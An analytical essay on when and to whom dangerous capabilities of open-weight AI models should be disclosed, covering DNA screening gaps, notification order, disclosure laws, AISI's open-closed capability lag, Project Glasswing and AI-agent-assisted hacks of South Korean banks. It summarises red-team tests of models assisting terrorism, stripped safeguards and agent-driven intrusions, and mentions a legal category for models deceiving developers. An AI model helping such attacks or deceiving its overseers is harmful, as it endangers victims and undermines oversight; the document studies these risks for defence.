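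*How to secure the DNA supply chain*, a strategy from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), estimates that roughly 80% of commercial suppliers need to screen orders before the risk falls meaningfully. It also calls synthetic DNA the most effective point to block a biological attack, partly because a few companies and countries dominate the supply of complex synthetic genes. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) turns the 80% estimate into a target for 2030, and also aims for 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous orders in realistic tests by then.

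Incomplete screening works only if attackers don't know which suppliers don't screen. If 80% of suppliers screen and a buyer picks one at random, the buyer has a one in five chance of avoiding a check. A buyer with a list of the companies that don't screen would avoid it every time. Joshua and colleagues therefore want published information to leave some doubt about which companies might let an order through. Unlike an embargo, this secrecy has no end date, and it makes it harder for the public to hold careless suppliers to account, though a regulator could still inspect them privately.

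Governments could close the gaps by making screening compulsory. A 2024 US framework allowed federal research money to go only to suppliers that screen, and an order from President Trump in May 2025 led to a rewrite. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, considers the resulting system workable for federally funded science but notes in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that it doesn't cover anyone else. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would make screening mandatory and provide for enforcement.

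Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that an American law could spread screening abroad, because foreign companies would have to screen if they wanted American customers. The law would not bind a supplier that never sells to Americans. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures.

Some laboratories can also make DNA on a benchtop machine instead of ordering it from a supplier. Diggans said in AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) that US policy encourages equipment makers to check their customers as DNA suppliers do. That helps, but an equipment maker checks the buyer once, whereas a DNA supplier can examine every sequence ordered.

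### Hazards with no supplier in the way

Alexanian thinks biology has an unusually clear point for a safeguard, because a design can't hurt anyone until somebody produces it. Hacking has no close equivalent. A person who uses GLM-5.3 to attack a company needs a computer, an internet connection and a target, and no supplier reviews the attack before it begins. Vendors can patch the flaws the attack exploits, but only one program at a time, whereas the Paraphrase team could work with the makers of a handful of screening tools.

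Some other uses leave even less to repair. When someone runs an open-weight model at home to write scam messages or make fake sexual images of a classmate, the model's output is itself the harmful product. Email services and social networks may catch some of it when the person sends it, but they can't install a patch that makes the next message or picture fail.

Even in biology, DNA screening covers only part of the danger. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* quotes Horvitz warning that AI could help people misuse biology in areas beyond proteins. If a chatbot gave dangerous laboratory advice to someone who already had the material, that person would not need to order DNA, so suppliers would have nothing to check.

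## Who should be told when the model cannot be fixed

The researchers who found the gap in DNA screening could start with the handful of companies that made the software that needed repair. Someone who discovers that a downloaded model can break into company networks has no similar group to tell, because the developer, who would normally write the patch, can't change the copies. Other people can each reduce the harm somewhat, but some need an hour to act and others need months, and each additional person who knows makes a leak more likely.

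### What each recipient can do

Before the weights are public, the developer is the most important party to tell, because it can still withhold them. After release, it can warn users, publish a safer successor or change its next release. A warning can go on the download page within hours. It would help a business that uses the model in an agent strangers can hijack, but it may also lead someone who wants a model that writes exploits to choose this one.

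A safer successor takes weeks if the developer only adds refusal training, and probably months if it tries to remove the ability. Honest users will often switch to it eventually, since newer models tend to be better. Changing the next release does not affect existing copies, but it is probably the most valuable step, because the next model would otherwise be more dangerous than this one. Moonshot's filtering of K3.1 Pro was a modest example.

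The developer may also fail to act on the report. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) describes AI companies with too few staff to read reports, no clear channel for receiving them, and policies that exclude real problems. A company that sells access to the model also has a reason to downplay the finding.

Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can label a model, ask users to identify themselves before downloading it, or remove versions with their safeguards stripped out. They can do most of this within days. But users re-upload models under new names, and a removal can draw attention to a file that few people had noticed. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites analyses that found numerous open-weight models fine-tuned to do harmful tasks or to disable safeguards.

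Companies that run the model for customers have more control, because they see the requests. They can add filters, watch for suspicious accounts and cut customers off within days if they have the staff. O'Brien and colleagues also list refusing to host a model at all. But a customer whom one company turns away can go to another, or rent the hardware and run the weights privately. These measures work best for very large models, which few people can run themselves.

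Government evaluators can check whether the claim is true, though they can't repair the model. This check is useful because a finder with one alarming result may have made a mistake, or may have found something that last year's models could do just as well. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a government evaluator should also test other models of similar size to see how widespread the ability is. CAISI and its British counterpart have taken between one and several weeks to produce a published assessment. They also answer to politicians, who may want the result kept quiet (as with the pause in CAISI's reports) or used as advertising.

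The agencies that defend networks or public health can reach people that a finder can't. O'Brien and colleagues propose the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) as the American lead for hacking and the Department of Health and Human Services for biological weapons. An agency can send an alert to hospitals or power companies in a day, but they may take months to act on it. Some governments also attack other countries' networks, so a finder who reports a new hacking ability can't be sure that officials will use the information only for defence.

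If the model exploits a weakness in a specific product, the product's maker is the only party on the list that can end that particular danger. A good team may need days, but others may need months, as the PHP Foundation did.

The public includes everyone the finder couldn't identify: small businesses using the model, researchers who could check the result, and customers who might press a company to patch faster. Publishing the finding reaches all of them at once, along with any attackers who read the news.

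### Who should hear first

A sensible rule is to give early notice to those who can reduce the harm and need time to do so before the finding is public. A software maker with an unpatched flaw meets both conditions. A hosting site can usually reduce the harm a little, but it can post a warning on the day of publication, so it loses little by hearing when everyone else does. The developer of a released model needs time to train a successor, but it can do that just as well after publication.

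The developer has a much weaker claim to an embargo than in ordinary software disclosure, because a repair will never reach the copies already downloaded. A finder shouldn't wait three months for one, but a few days' notice is still reasonable, since the developer might spot an error in the test or want to prepare its own service.

The protein team roughly followed this order, starting with DNA suppliers and the makers of their software. Z.ai seems to have aimed for the same order with the individual flaws GLM-5.3 found, while announcing the model's general ability to everyone. Both cases show that a finder can split a finding and send the parts to different people. For example, a finder can say publicly that a model is good at exploiting browsers without releasing a working exploit.

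The rule is harder to apply when many people qualify. Suppose each person told in confidence has a 2% chance of leaking, independently of the others. The chance that nobody leaks is 96% with two recipients but only about 45% with 40. A finder who wants to tell 40 companies should therefore have a public statement ready by the day they send the first email.

Private notice is also unfair, because the companies that get it are usually large and well connected, while their smaller competitors learn about the problem from the news. This unfairness is sometimes justified, because a few large companies protect most users. But the finder should be able to say what each recipient will do with the extra time. A government that wants to be told first but has no plan for reducing the harm doesn't meet the rule.

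The rule also doesn't set an end date. The finder needs to choose one before telling anyone, because otherwise every recipient who is behind schedule has a reason to ask for another month. They should still publish early if attacks begin or the details leak.

### When publishing does less harm than waiting

A very simple model helps to show what the choice depends on. Let q be the share of capable attackers who know about the ability, and f the share of the harm that defenders prevent. The harm per day is then proportional to

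q(1 − f).

Publishing usually raises both numbers, because attackers and defenders read the same announcement. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Situation | If the finder waits | If the finder publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers can easily discover the ability, and defenders don't know about it | q = 0.5, f = 0, harm = 0.5 | q = 0.8, f = 0.5, harm = 0.4 |
| Few attackers know, and defenders are already making a private repair | q = 0.1, f = 0.4, harm = 0.06 | q = 0.6, f = 0.3, harm = 0.42 |

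Publishing is slightly better than waiting if half the attackers already know about the capability, but waiting is seven times better if only a tenth know and a fix is coming.

The hacking ability of GLM-5.3 resembles the first row, since anyone could download the model and try it. So does the hijacking of DeepSeek agents, because CAISI had no way to contact most of the businesses at risk. The gap in DNA screening resembles the second row, because attackers couldn't easily test for it and a repair was under way. The individual software flaws that GLM-5.3 found also resembled the second row initially, but they became closer to the first once other people could use the same model to look for them.

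The second row's result is more secure than the first's. In the second row, publishing is better than waiting only if it lets defenders prevent more than 90% of the harm, which no announcement is likely to achieve. In the first row, the threshold is 37.5%. If the victims are mostly neglected networks whose owners don't read security warnings, publishing might raise f to only 0.3. The harm would then be 0.56 rather than 0.4, and waiting would be better. So the case for publishing a widely known ability depends on whether anyone will act on the news.

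Private warnings can also work as well as publishing. If the finder in the first row tells only the companies that run the model and the agencies that defend networks, and this prevents a fifth of the harm without informing any attackers, the result is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, the same as publishing. The best plan may be to warn these groups privately and publish a short time later.

The model's most serious omission is time, because attackers can learn of an ability the day it is announced, while defenders need weeks to respond. Suppose that publishing in the first row raises q to 0.8 immediately, but f stays at zero for 30 days before rising to 0.5. During that month, publishing causes 0.3 more harm per day than waiting, or 9 units in total. After that it causes 0.1 less per day, so it needs another 90 days to make up the difference. Publishing therefore reduces total harm only after 120 days,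 by which time a better open-weight model may well have been released. But attackers who can test a model themselves won't stay ignorant for 120 days, so q would also rise if the finder waited.

The model also treats all attackers as equal and their number as fixed. Publicity may attract people who hadn't thought of attacking anyone. If it increased the number of capable attackers by a third, the harm from publishing in the first row would rise from 0.4 to about 0.53, slightly more than the harm from waiting. A single hostile government with a skilled laboratory could matter more than thousands of amateurs, although it barely affects q. These limits make the model unsuitable for calculating an answer, but it is useful for finding out which number two people disagree about.

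### Proposals for a reporting system

O'Brien and colleagues propose a permanent system for reporting such findings. They interviewed 66 experts and borrowed the basic structure from coordinated disclosure. A finder, who might work for a developer, a government or a testing company, or work independently, reports a dangerous capability to a single coordinator. The coordinator judges how serious the capability is and sends the report to a working group of agencies and companies that deal with that kind of risk. The most urgent cases go to the National Security Council.

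They want Congress to put the coordinator inside the US government, with about 15 staff and $8 million a year, to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. They also want a shared scale for deciding what to do with a report, modelled on one CISA uses for software flaws. That scale sorts flaws by the response they need, from tracking them to acting at once, instead of scoring each out of ten.

A single place to report dangerous capabilities would help outsiders. O'Brien and colleagues found no clear place in the US government for them to send such reports, and note that people who see no trustworthy private route may post their results online. Outsiders also run legal risks, since someone who gets a model to work out classified nuclear information may commit a crime by receiving it, even if they meant to warn the government.

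The proposal fits closed models much better than open ones. By its own account, it can prevent harm only if attackers don't yet know about the ability or don't have access to a model that has it. Publishing the weights gives them access, so preventing harm depends entirely on their ignorance of the ability, which is the q in the model above. They will soon discover a hacking ability that anyone can test at home.

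O'Brien and colleagues work through an example involving an openly available tool for designing viruses. But in the detailed scenario, academics find the problem before the developer releases the new version, and officials expect an open equivalent within 6 to 12 months. The agencies use that time to improve DNA screening and ask the developer to restrict access. This is a good plan for a problem found before release, but it doesn't cover what to do when the academics start testing the day after release, as most outside testers of open-weight models do.

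The proposal also excludes reporting systems in China, on the reasonable ground that most advanced developers were American in 2024. The open-weight models that have since caused the most concern came from Beijing and Hangzhou. An American coordinator could still warn American defenders about them, but it couldn't count on reports from their developers. President Trump also ended part of the American system when he revoked the 2023 order that required companies to report test results. The closest replacement may be the classified testing he ordered in June 2026.

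*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) focuses instead on outside testers. It proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, rules of conduct for testers, and disclosure programmes in which AI companies promise not to take legal action against testers who follow those rules. It also calls for a shared system for sending reports to everyone affected by a flaw, since one flaw may affect several developers and the businesses that use their models.

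A shared reporting system is the most useful of these ideas for open weights. A promise not to sue matters less, because a tester who has legally downloaded the model needs no account or permission. But a report on a popular base model may concern hundreds of companies that have built on it, and no tester could write to them all. A shared system could reach those that had signed up. Like any long list of recipients, it would be prone to leaks, so it is better suited to warnings that companies can act on immediately than to information that must stay secret for months.

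### What the law requires now

California, New York and the European Union all require some developers to report serious events, but none clearly requires anyone to report finding a dangerous capability in a model that is already public.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
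| What they report | Critical safety incidents | The same | Serious incidents |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that one occurred | Without undue delay |

The California law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. A test showing that a model can write exploits doesn't fit any of them.

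Even a successful attack might not count, because a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For hacking, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal used an open-weight model but directed each step, the attack would probably fall outside the definition, however much damage it did. Another part of the definition covers unauthorised changes to a model's weights that lead to death or injury, but a licence such as GLM-5.3's authorises almost any change in advance.

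New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same definitions but sets a shorter deadline. In both states, a developer that discovers an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a memo in which Governor Kathy Hochul wrote that a developer reporting an incident with a model modified by third parties may describe the limits of what it knows. That is realistic, since the developer of an open-weight model may first hear of the incident from a journalist.

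Both states require more of developers before a release than after it. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments when it deploys a new model, which includes letting others copy and modify it. So if such a company found a dangerous ability during its risk assessment, the public should learn something about it by the release. But if an outsider found the same ability three months later, the company would have no duty to publish anything until it released a new or substantially modified model.

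Neither California nor New York requires an outside finder to report, but both allow it. The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) links to a portal where the public can report critical safety incidents confidentially. Cal OES may review these reports, but it is only required to review those from developers. The California law lets officials share a report with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and state agencies, and the New York law allows sharing with other government bodies. Neither law sets out a way to tell a software maker, a hosting site or a company running the model, so a report could arrive on time and still not reach anyone able to reduce the harm.

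Tse and colleagues note that the EU duty to track and report serious incidents covers openly licensed models if they pose systemic risk. Someone who modifies a model can also become its legal provider if the changes significantly affect its capabilities or risk. In principle this could cover a person who turns a general model into a hacking tool, although an anonymous uploader is unlikely to report to EU authorities. The Act's definition of a serious incident again requires harm, not just the ability to cause it.

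The EU does have one procedure that a capability can trigger. Article 90, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, lets a scientific panel send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The panel needs reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate.

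The European Commission appointed 60 independent experts to this panel on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The implementing regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires at least a simple majority for an alert, so if all 60 vote, 31 must agree. An outside finder can't issue an alert, but could presumably send the evidence to a member. Among the existing laws, this one best fits a finding about a published model, because nobody has to be hurt first. But an alert can start an investigation, which is slower than warning the people at risk.

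As written, all three laws can apply to a foreign developer. California's definition of a developer doesn't mention location. New York's law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The EU law covers anyone who places a model on the EU market. But a duty to report is much harder to enforce against a company with no staff or property in the country, and a company that has already published its weights has less to lose from being excluded from the market than one that sells access.

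The computing threshold may exclude some of these companies anyway. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per weight for each token of training data. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, so even if it used all of them on every token, it would need about 52 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. Large models often use only a fraction of their weights on each token, which would raise the number of tokens needed, though reinforcement learning would add some computation. GLM-5.3 could therefore be as good at hacking as a restricted American model and still fall below the American states' threshold. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, which should cover more models.

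Tse and colleagues report that China's main cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, also recommends stronger rules on disclosing risks, to be worked out between developers and open-source communities. Although the recommendation is not binding, it may carry more weight with a Beijing company than a New York state law would.

### A finder with no duty and no obvious recipient

Little of this helps a finder outside government and the AI industry, such as Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of the internet. In July 2026 it published a pilot test of whether AI models would help someone preparing an attack. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Two of the 27 were open-weight models whose safety training other people had removed, and both were available on ordinary model-sharing sites.

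The testers drew up a list of 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tried 26 of them. They sent each request once, with no follow-up and no attempt at a jailbreak, and stated the purpose as harmful, neutral or research. They judged whether an answer gave real help by comparing it with what a competent person could find through web searches in about the same time.

About a third of the answers gave real help beyond that. The models refused 57% of requests outright. They answered another 15% after warning that the request was dangerous, so counting warnings would have made the models look safer than they were. They complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose and 42% of those that claimed to be research. The two modified models complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

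These last two numbers measure willingness, not ability, and if the testers spread their requests evenly, each model's score is based on only about 90 answers. But the scores do show that the safeguards in these copies were essentially gone. The safest models included both a closed one, Anthropic's Claude, and an open-weight one, Falcon3 from Abu Dhabi, though Falcon3 may not stay safe once someone modifies it.

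Tech Against Terrorism doesn't mention privately notifying the developers or hosting sites before it published. For the two modified models, it had little reason to wait under the rule. Their original developers couldn't withdraw them, and people looking for a model without safeguards could already find one. The hosting sites could have removed the files, but they could also do that after publication. The closed models are different because their developers could have fixed particular gaps within days. For those models, it makes sense to send the developers the exact requests that worked and publish only the overall scores, at least until the developers have had a chance to respond.

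None of the reporting duties would have applied, because Tech Against Terrorism isn't a developer and nobody was hurt in its tests. Its separate record of real cases lists more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help, linked to more than 70 deaths. That averages two or three deaths per case, but the catastrophic risk in both American state laws starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured in one incident. A series of smaller attacks could kill far more than 50 people without a developer having to report any of them.

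Tech Against Terrorism asks developers to try removing their own models' safeguards before publishing the weights, and to report what happened. It says it knows of no major open-weight release that came with such a test, which overlooks OpenAI's study of gpt-oss. The request is still a good one, because it would produce the finding while the developer could still act on it. Tech Against Terrorism also wants companies that run modified models at scale to check who their customers are, which would give anyone who later finds a dangerous capability at least one more useful place to send a warning.

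## Warning defenders and using the time before attackers catch up

A warning about an open-weight model usually comes after people have downloaded it. But closed models have so far reached each new level of hacking ability first, so testing the best closed model also gives a rough forecast of what anyone will be able to download some months later. The UK's AISI calls this gap between closed and open models preparation time. Governments can use it to warn hospitals and banks before a comparable open-weight model is released, though the warning only helps if the hospitals and banks can finish something useful by then.

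### How AISI measured the lag

In a July 2026 study, AISI matched two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with earlier closed models that performed about as well. The lag is the number of months between the release of the closed model and that of the matching open-weight model.

The narrow tests were 70 tasks in areas such as finding flaws, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. AISI graded them by who could typically solve them: 18 were for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years in the field, and 8 for an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. The broader tests were cyber ranges, including "The Last Ones", the imitation company network that AISI also used to test Kimi K3.

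| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | "The Last Ones" | None (it did worse than Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |

AISI's headline figure of four to seven months leaves out the last row, where DeepSeek's model did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and not the best of its time. Leaving it out is reasonable for a warning, because an attacker can choose the best open-weight model available. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025, but the earlier figure comes from internal tests, so outsiders can't easily check how much the gap has narrowed.

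AISI trusts results from the ranges less than results from the narrow tasks because it has fewer ranges. It also can't tell why a model gets stuck. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 through step 11 of "The Last Ones" and then stalled, either because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't follow a long plan through. If planning was the problem, better software around the model might get it further without changing the weights.

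The open-weight models were also much cheaper. A full run on a range, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. Someone could run V4 Pro about 71 times for the price of one Opus run, although it would usually get less far. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On those that Opus 4.5 and V4 Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28. AISI based these figures on the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other providers, so an attacker's real costs could differ.

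The study probably overstates the lag slightly, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models. It covers only hacking, and the ranges had no active defenders. AISI also warned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

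### From a lag to a date

Defenders can forecast when open-weight models will match a closed model by adding the lag to the closed model's release date. For Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, the newer lag gives a forecast of August to November 2026, and the older lag of six to ten months gives October 2026 to February 2027.

GLM-5.3, which was about as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits, came out around 28 August. So the newer estimate was right, and anyone who planned around the 2025 figures would have been at least a month late.

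However, this depends on which test one trusts. Epoch AI's index put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. That would be January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The gap is clearer for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on AISI's own ranges. Its weights came out in November, about five months later.

Two cases are a small sample, and the lag, which has already shrunk, could shrink again. Planning for the early end of the range makes sense because a bank that is ready in August loses little if the model arrives in November.

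Australia's cyber agency, the ASD, was more pessimistic. iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'* quotes the agency as saying it is "no longer safe" to assume attackers will be many months behind. The ASD said this because researchers had reproduced many of Mythos's discoveries with cheap open-weight models. But finding a flaw again is easier than finding it the first time, particularly for someone who knows roughly where to look, so these results weaken the case for a lag but don't refute it.

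Defenders get less time than the lag between closed and open-weight models suggests, because the lag starts when the closed model comes out and most organisations hear about the danger later.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview |
| 1 May | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre publishes its advice |
| 22 May | South Korea's financial regulator meets banks' security chiefs |
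| 22 June | Five allied governments' cyber agencies issue a joint warning |
| 27 August | More than 100 companies publish an open letter |
| About 28 August | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 |
| 8 September | Three US agencies publish an advisory on Chinese AI companies |
| 30 September | Breaches at South Korean financial firms come to light |

A company that acted on the British advice had almost four months before anyone could download GLM-5.3, while one that waited for the open letter had about a day.

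### What governments told organisations to do

Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" because he expected AI to uncover many hidden flaws in quick succession, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*. In Computer Weekly, he blamed technical debt, the old weaknesses that companies have put off repairing.

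The NCSC wanted organisations to start with whatever attackers can reach from the internet, then work inwards to cloud systems and on-premises machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled "Vulnerability Patch Wave"*. They should install updates automatically wherever they can, including on devices with built-in software, according to SQ Magazine. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* adds an exception for safety-critical systems and lists slower measures, such as dedicated computers for administrators, active searches for intruders, and software designs that prevent common memory errors.

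Security agencies have recommended most of this advice for years, so an organisation that follows it will benefit even if the forecast is wrong. But the advice to install updates doesn't help anyone whose supplier has stopped making them.

On 22 June, NSA (2026) published a statement by the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. According to CyberScoop, the agencies expected advanced hacking ability to become broadly available within the year, despite companies' efforts to restrict it. The statement cited no secret evidence for this, but GLM-5.3's weights were released less than ten weeks later. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services signed an open letter about hospitals, water treatment plants and other essential services. beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*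 (2026) quotes the letter's warning of "a limited window" for strengthening defences.

The American advisory of 8 September was instead about distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI (2026) wrote it for AI developers. They accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, of distilling American companies' models on a huge scale and against their terms of use, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

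They told US AI companies to do three things:

- look for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, such as a new account that immediately runs at its maximum allowance;
- subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful for training;
- share what they learn with other AI companies, cloud providers and API resellers.

The NCSC's advice is about using the lag. The advisory is meant to lengthen it, and doesn't explain how a hospital, for example, should protect its network. Lengthening the lag could work if Chinese developers depend on distillation as much as the agencies believe. The agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched only about five weeks before K3. If they are right, open-weight developers can start training on data from a new closed model almost immediately.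 But altering answers could harm an honest customer whose heavy use looks suspicious, and it would not affect GLM-5.3, which people had already downloaded.

### Project Glasswing and the repair backlog

Project Glasswing, which began in April, was the main attempt to repair software in the months before attackers catch up. Selected organisations used Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws. The search worked very well, finding more than 10,000.

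Repairs went much more slowly. In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reported a critical review by the security company VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 listed as reported to maintainers. About 4% had a recorded fix seven months after Glasswing began.

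This percentage may make progress look worse than it is. The ledger contains only about half as many flaws as the participants found, and they may have repaired some in their own products without listing them. Maintainers may also have received many of the reports too recently to act on them. But even if the true number of fixes were five times as high, most of the flaws in the ledger would still be unfixed.

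Repair is slow because most of the work, from confirming a flaw to testing the fix, comes after discovery. Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* reports that the NCSC thinks searching for flaws with AI helps only organisations that have the staff and procedures to confirm and fix what they find. The PHP Foundation had known about one of the PHP2Shell flaws since 2024, so a model better at finding flaws would not have solved its problem.

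Suppose a model finds 300 real flaws a week in a group of projects whose maintainers can fix 100. After 20 weeks, the maintainers have fixed 2,000 flaws and have 4,000 waiting. If a better model doubles the rate of discovery, the backlog grows to 10,000 and the number of fixes stays the same. (These numbers are invented, and the extra flaws would still be useful if they helped maintainers choose which to fix first.)

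A patch can make things worse for anyone who doesn't install it, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions to see what changed.

Glasswing was still worth doing, because every repair it produced removed a flaw that someone with GLM-5.3 might otherwise have found. But extra money for maintainers would probably have done more good than extra flaw reports. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, sensibly recommends that defenders use AI to prioritise and repair flaws as well as find them.

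### The attacks on South Korean financial firms

The breaches in South Korea became public about a month after GLM-5.3's weights were published. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) describes them as the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) reports that by 14 October they had affected 16 firms and exposed about 100,000 personal records. The victims included Shinhan Bank, KB Kookmin Bank, savings banks, online investment firms and cryptocurrency businesses. The records included names, contact details and resident registration numbers. Regulators had found no evidence that account or card numbers leaked, although some earlier news reports mentioned card information.

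The security company CrowdStrike gives the best account of the attacker's tools in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), published on 7 October. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) summarises the findings. To find flaws and break into services, the attacker mainly used ARTEX, an open-source Chinese program for penetration testing. Penetration testers attack a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. ARTEX needs a language model to direct it, and the attacker mostly used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model.

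The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and the closed model Grok 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's program for running coding agents, since the program can work with other companies' models. The attacker also asked Claude to help find Telegram groups that might buy the stolen data.

The link between these tools and the attacks is fairly strong, because the researchers found the session histories and settings on servers that the attacker controlled. The attacker's identity is much less certain. CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that this was a Chinese speaker who wanted money. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that in one session the user asked for help with a CV, first entering a birth date that would make them 19 and then giving their age as 26. Police had identified 28 internet addresses, most of which the attacker had used to hide. A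 week after CrowdStrike's report, regulators were still investigating whether one group had carried out all the attacks, so CrowdStrike's findings may not apply to all 16 firms.

CrowdStrike's report came out a day after Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. The report weakens his argument only a little, because GLM-5.3 had a supporting role and nobody has shown that any break-in depended on it.

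It is also unclear whether open weights mattered. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike's finding that the attacker probably reached DeepSeek's model through a company that resells API access. If so, the attacker didn't run the model in private, and the ability to do that is the main reason open weights are hard to police. The reseller could have monitored the requests or closed the account, though the attacker could then have gone elsewhere.

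The main evidence that AI made a difference is the speed of the attacks. CrowdStrike thought the tools had let one attacker carry out many intrusions in a short time, and the campaign lasted only from late September to early October. South Korea's president went further and said AI now makes hacking easy even for people without specialised skills. That may be true, but the attacker's skill level is unknown.

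The Korean campaign doesn't show that the newest open-weight models made a new kind of attack possible, because attackers had managed something similar with older closed models. Lawfare describes a hacker who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies.

Regulators also found deficiencies at 130 (23%) of the 555 financial companies they inspected. Common problems included missing security updates, poor oversight of systems that manufacturers no longer supported, and no round-the-clock monitoring. It would help to know how many of the 16 victims were among the 130. If the deficiencies made no difference to attackers, the number should be about four. A much higher number would suggest that ordinary maintenance could have prevented many of the breaches, whichever model the attacker used.

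Most likely, neglected systems made the campaign possible and AI made it faster and larger. Researchers could separate the two effects by running ARTEX with an older model against copies of the same systems, with and without the missing updates installed.

The breaches are better evidence about preparation. South Korea's financial sector had set up a taskforce on AI hacking in April, and the Financial Services Commission's *Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector to Boost Innovation* (2026) set out a detailed plan in May. Korean rules kept financial firms' internal systems separate from outside networks, which made it hard to use the best AI tools for defence. The commission offered exemptions to the 49 largest firms in three rounds, expecting to screen about 10 by July, another 10 to 20 by September, and the rest in the last quarter of the year.

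Even if everything went to plan, only 20 to 30 firms would have been screened by the time the attacks began. The commission offered smaller companies other help, including money for security tools and free checks, but there were hundreds of these companies and the checks covered at most 17. Financial News (2026) reported that on 9 September the Financial Supervisory Service, which inspects financial firms, complained that companies were failing to install critical patches. The regulator gave the sector until November to correct such problems, but the breaches came to light three weeks after the complaint.

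The regulators saw the danger early and chose mostly sensible measures, but their deadlines were too late, because a four-month lag from April ended in August. They could have kept the slow process for exemptions, where haste might create new openings for attackers, while requiring every firm to install critical patches by the end of July. The commission's chairman later admitted that the response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas".

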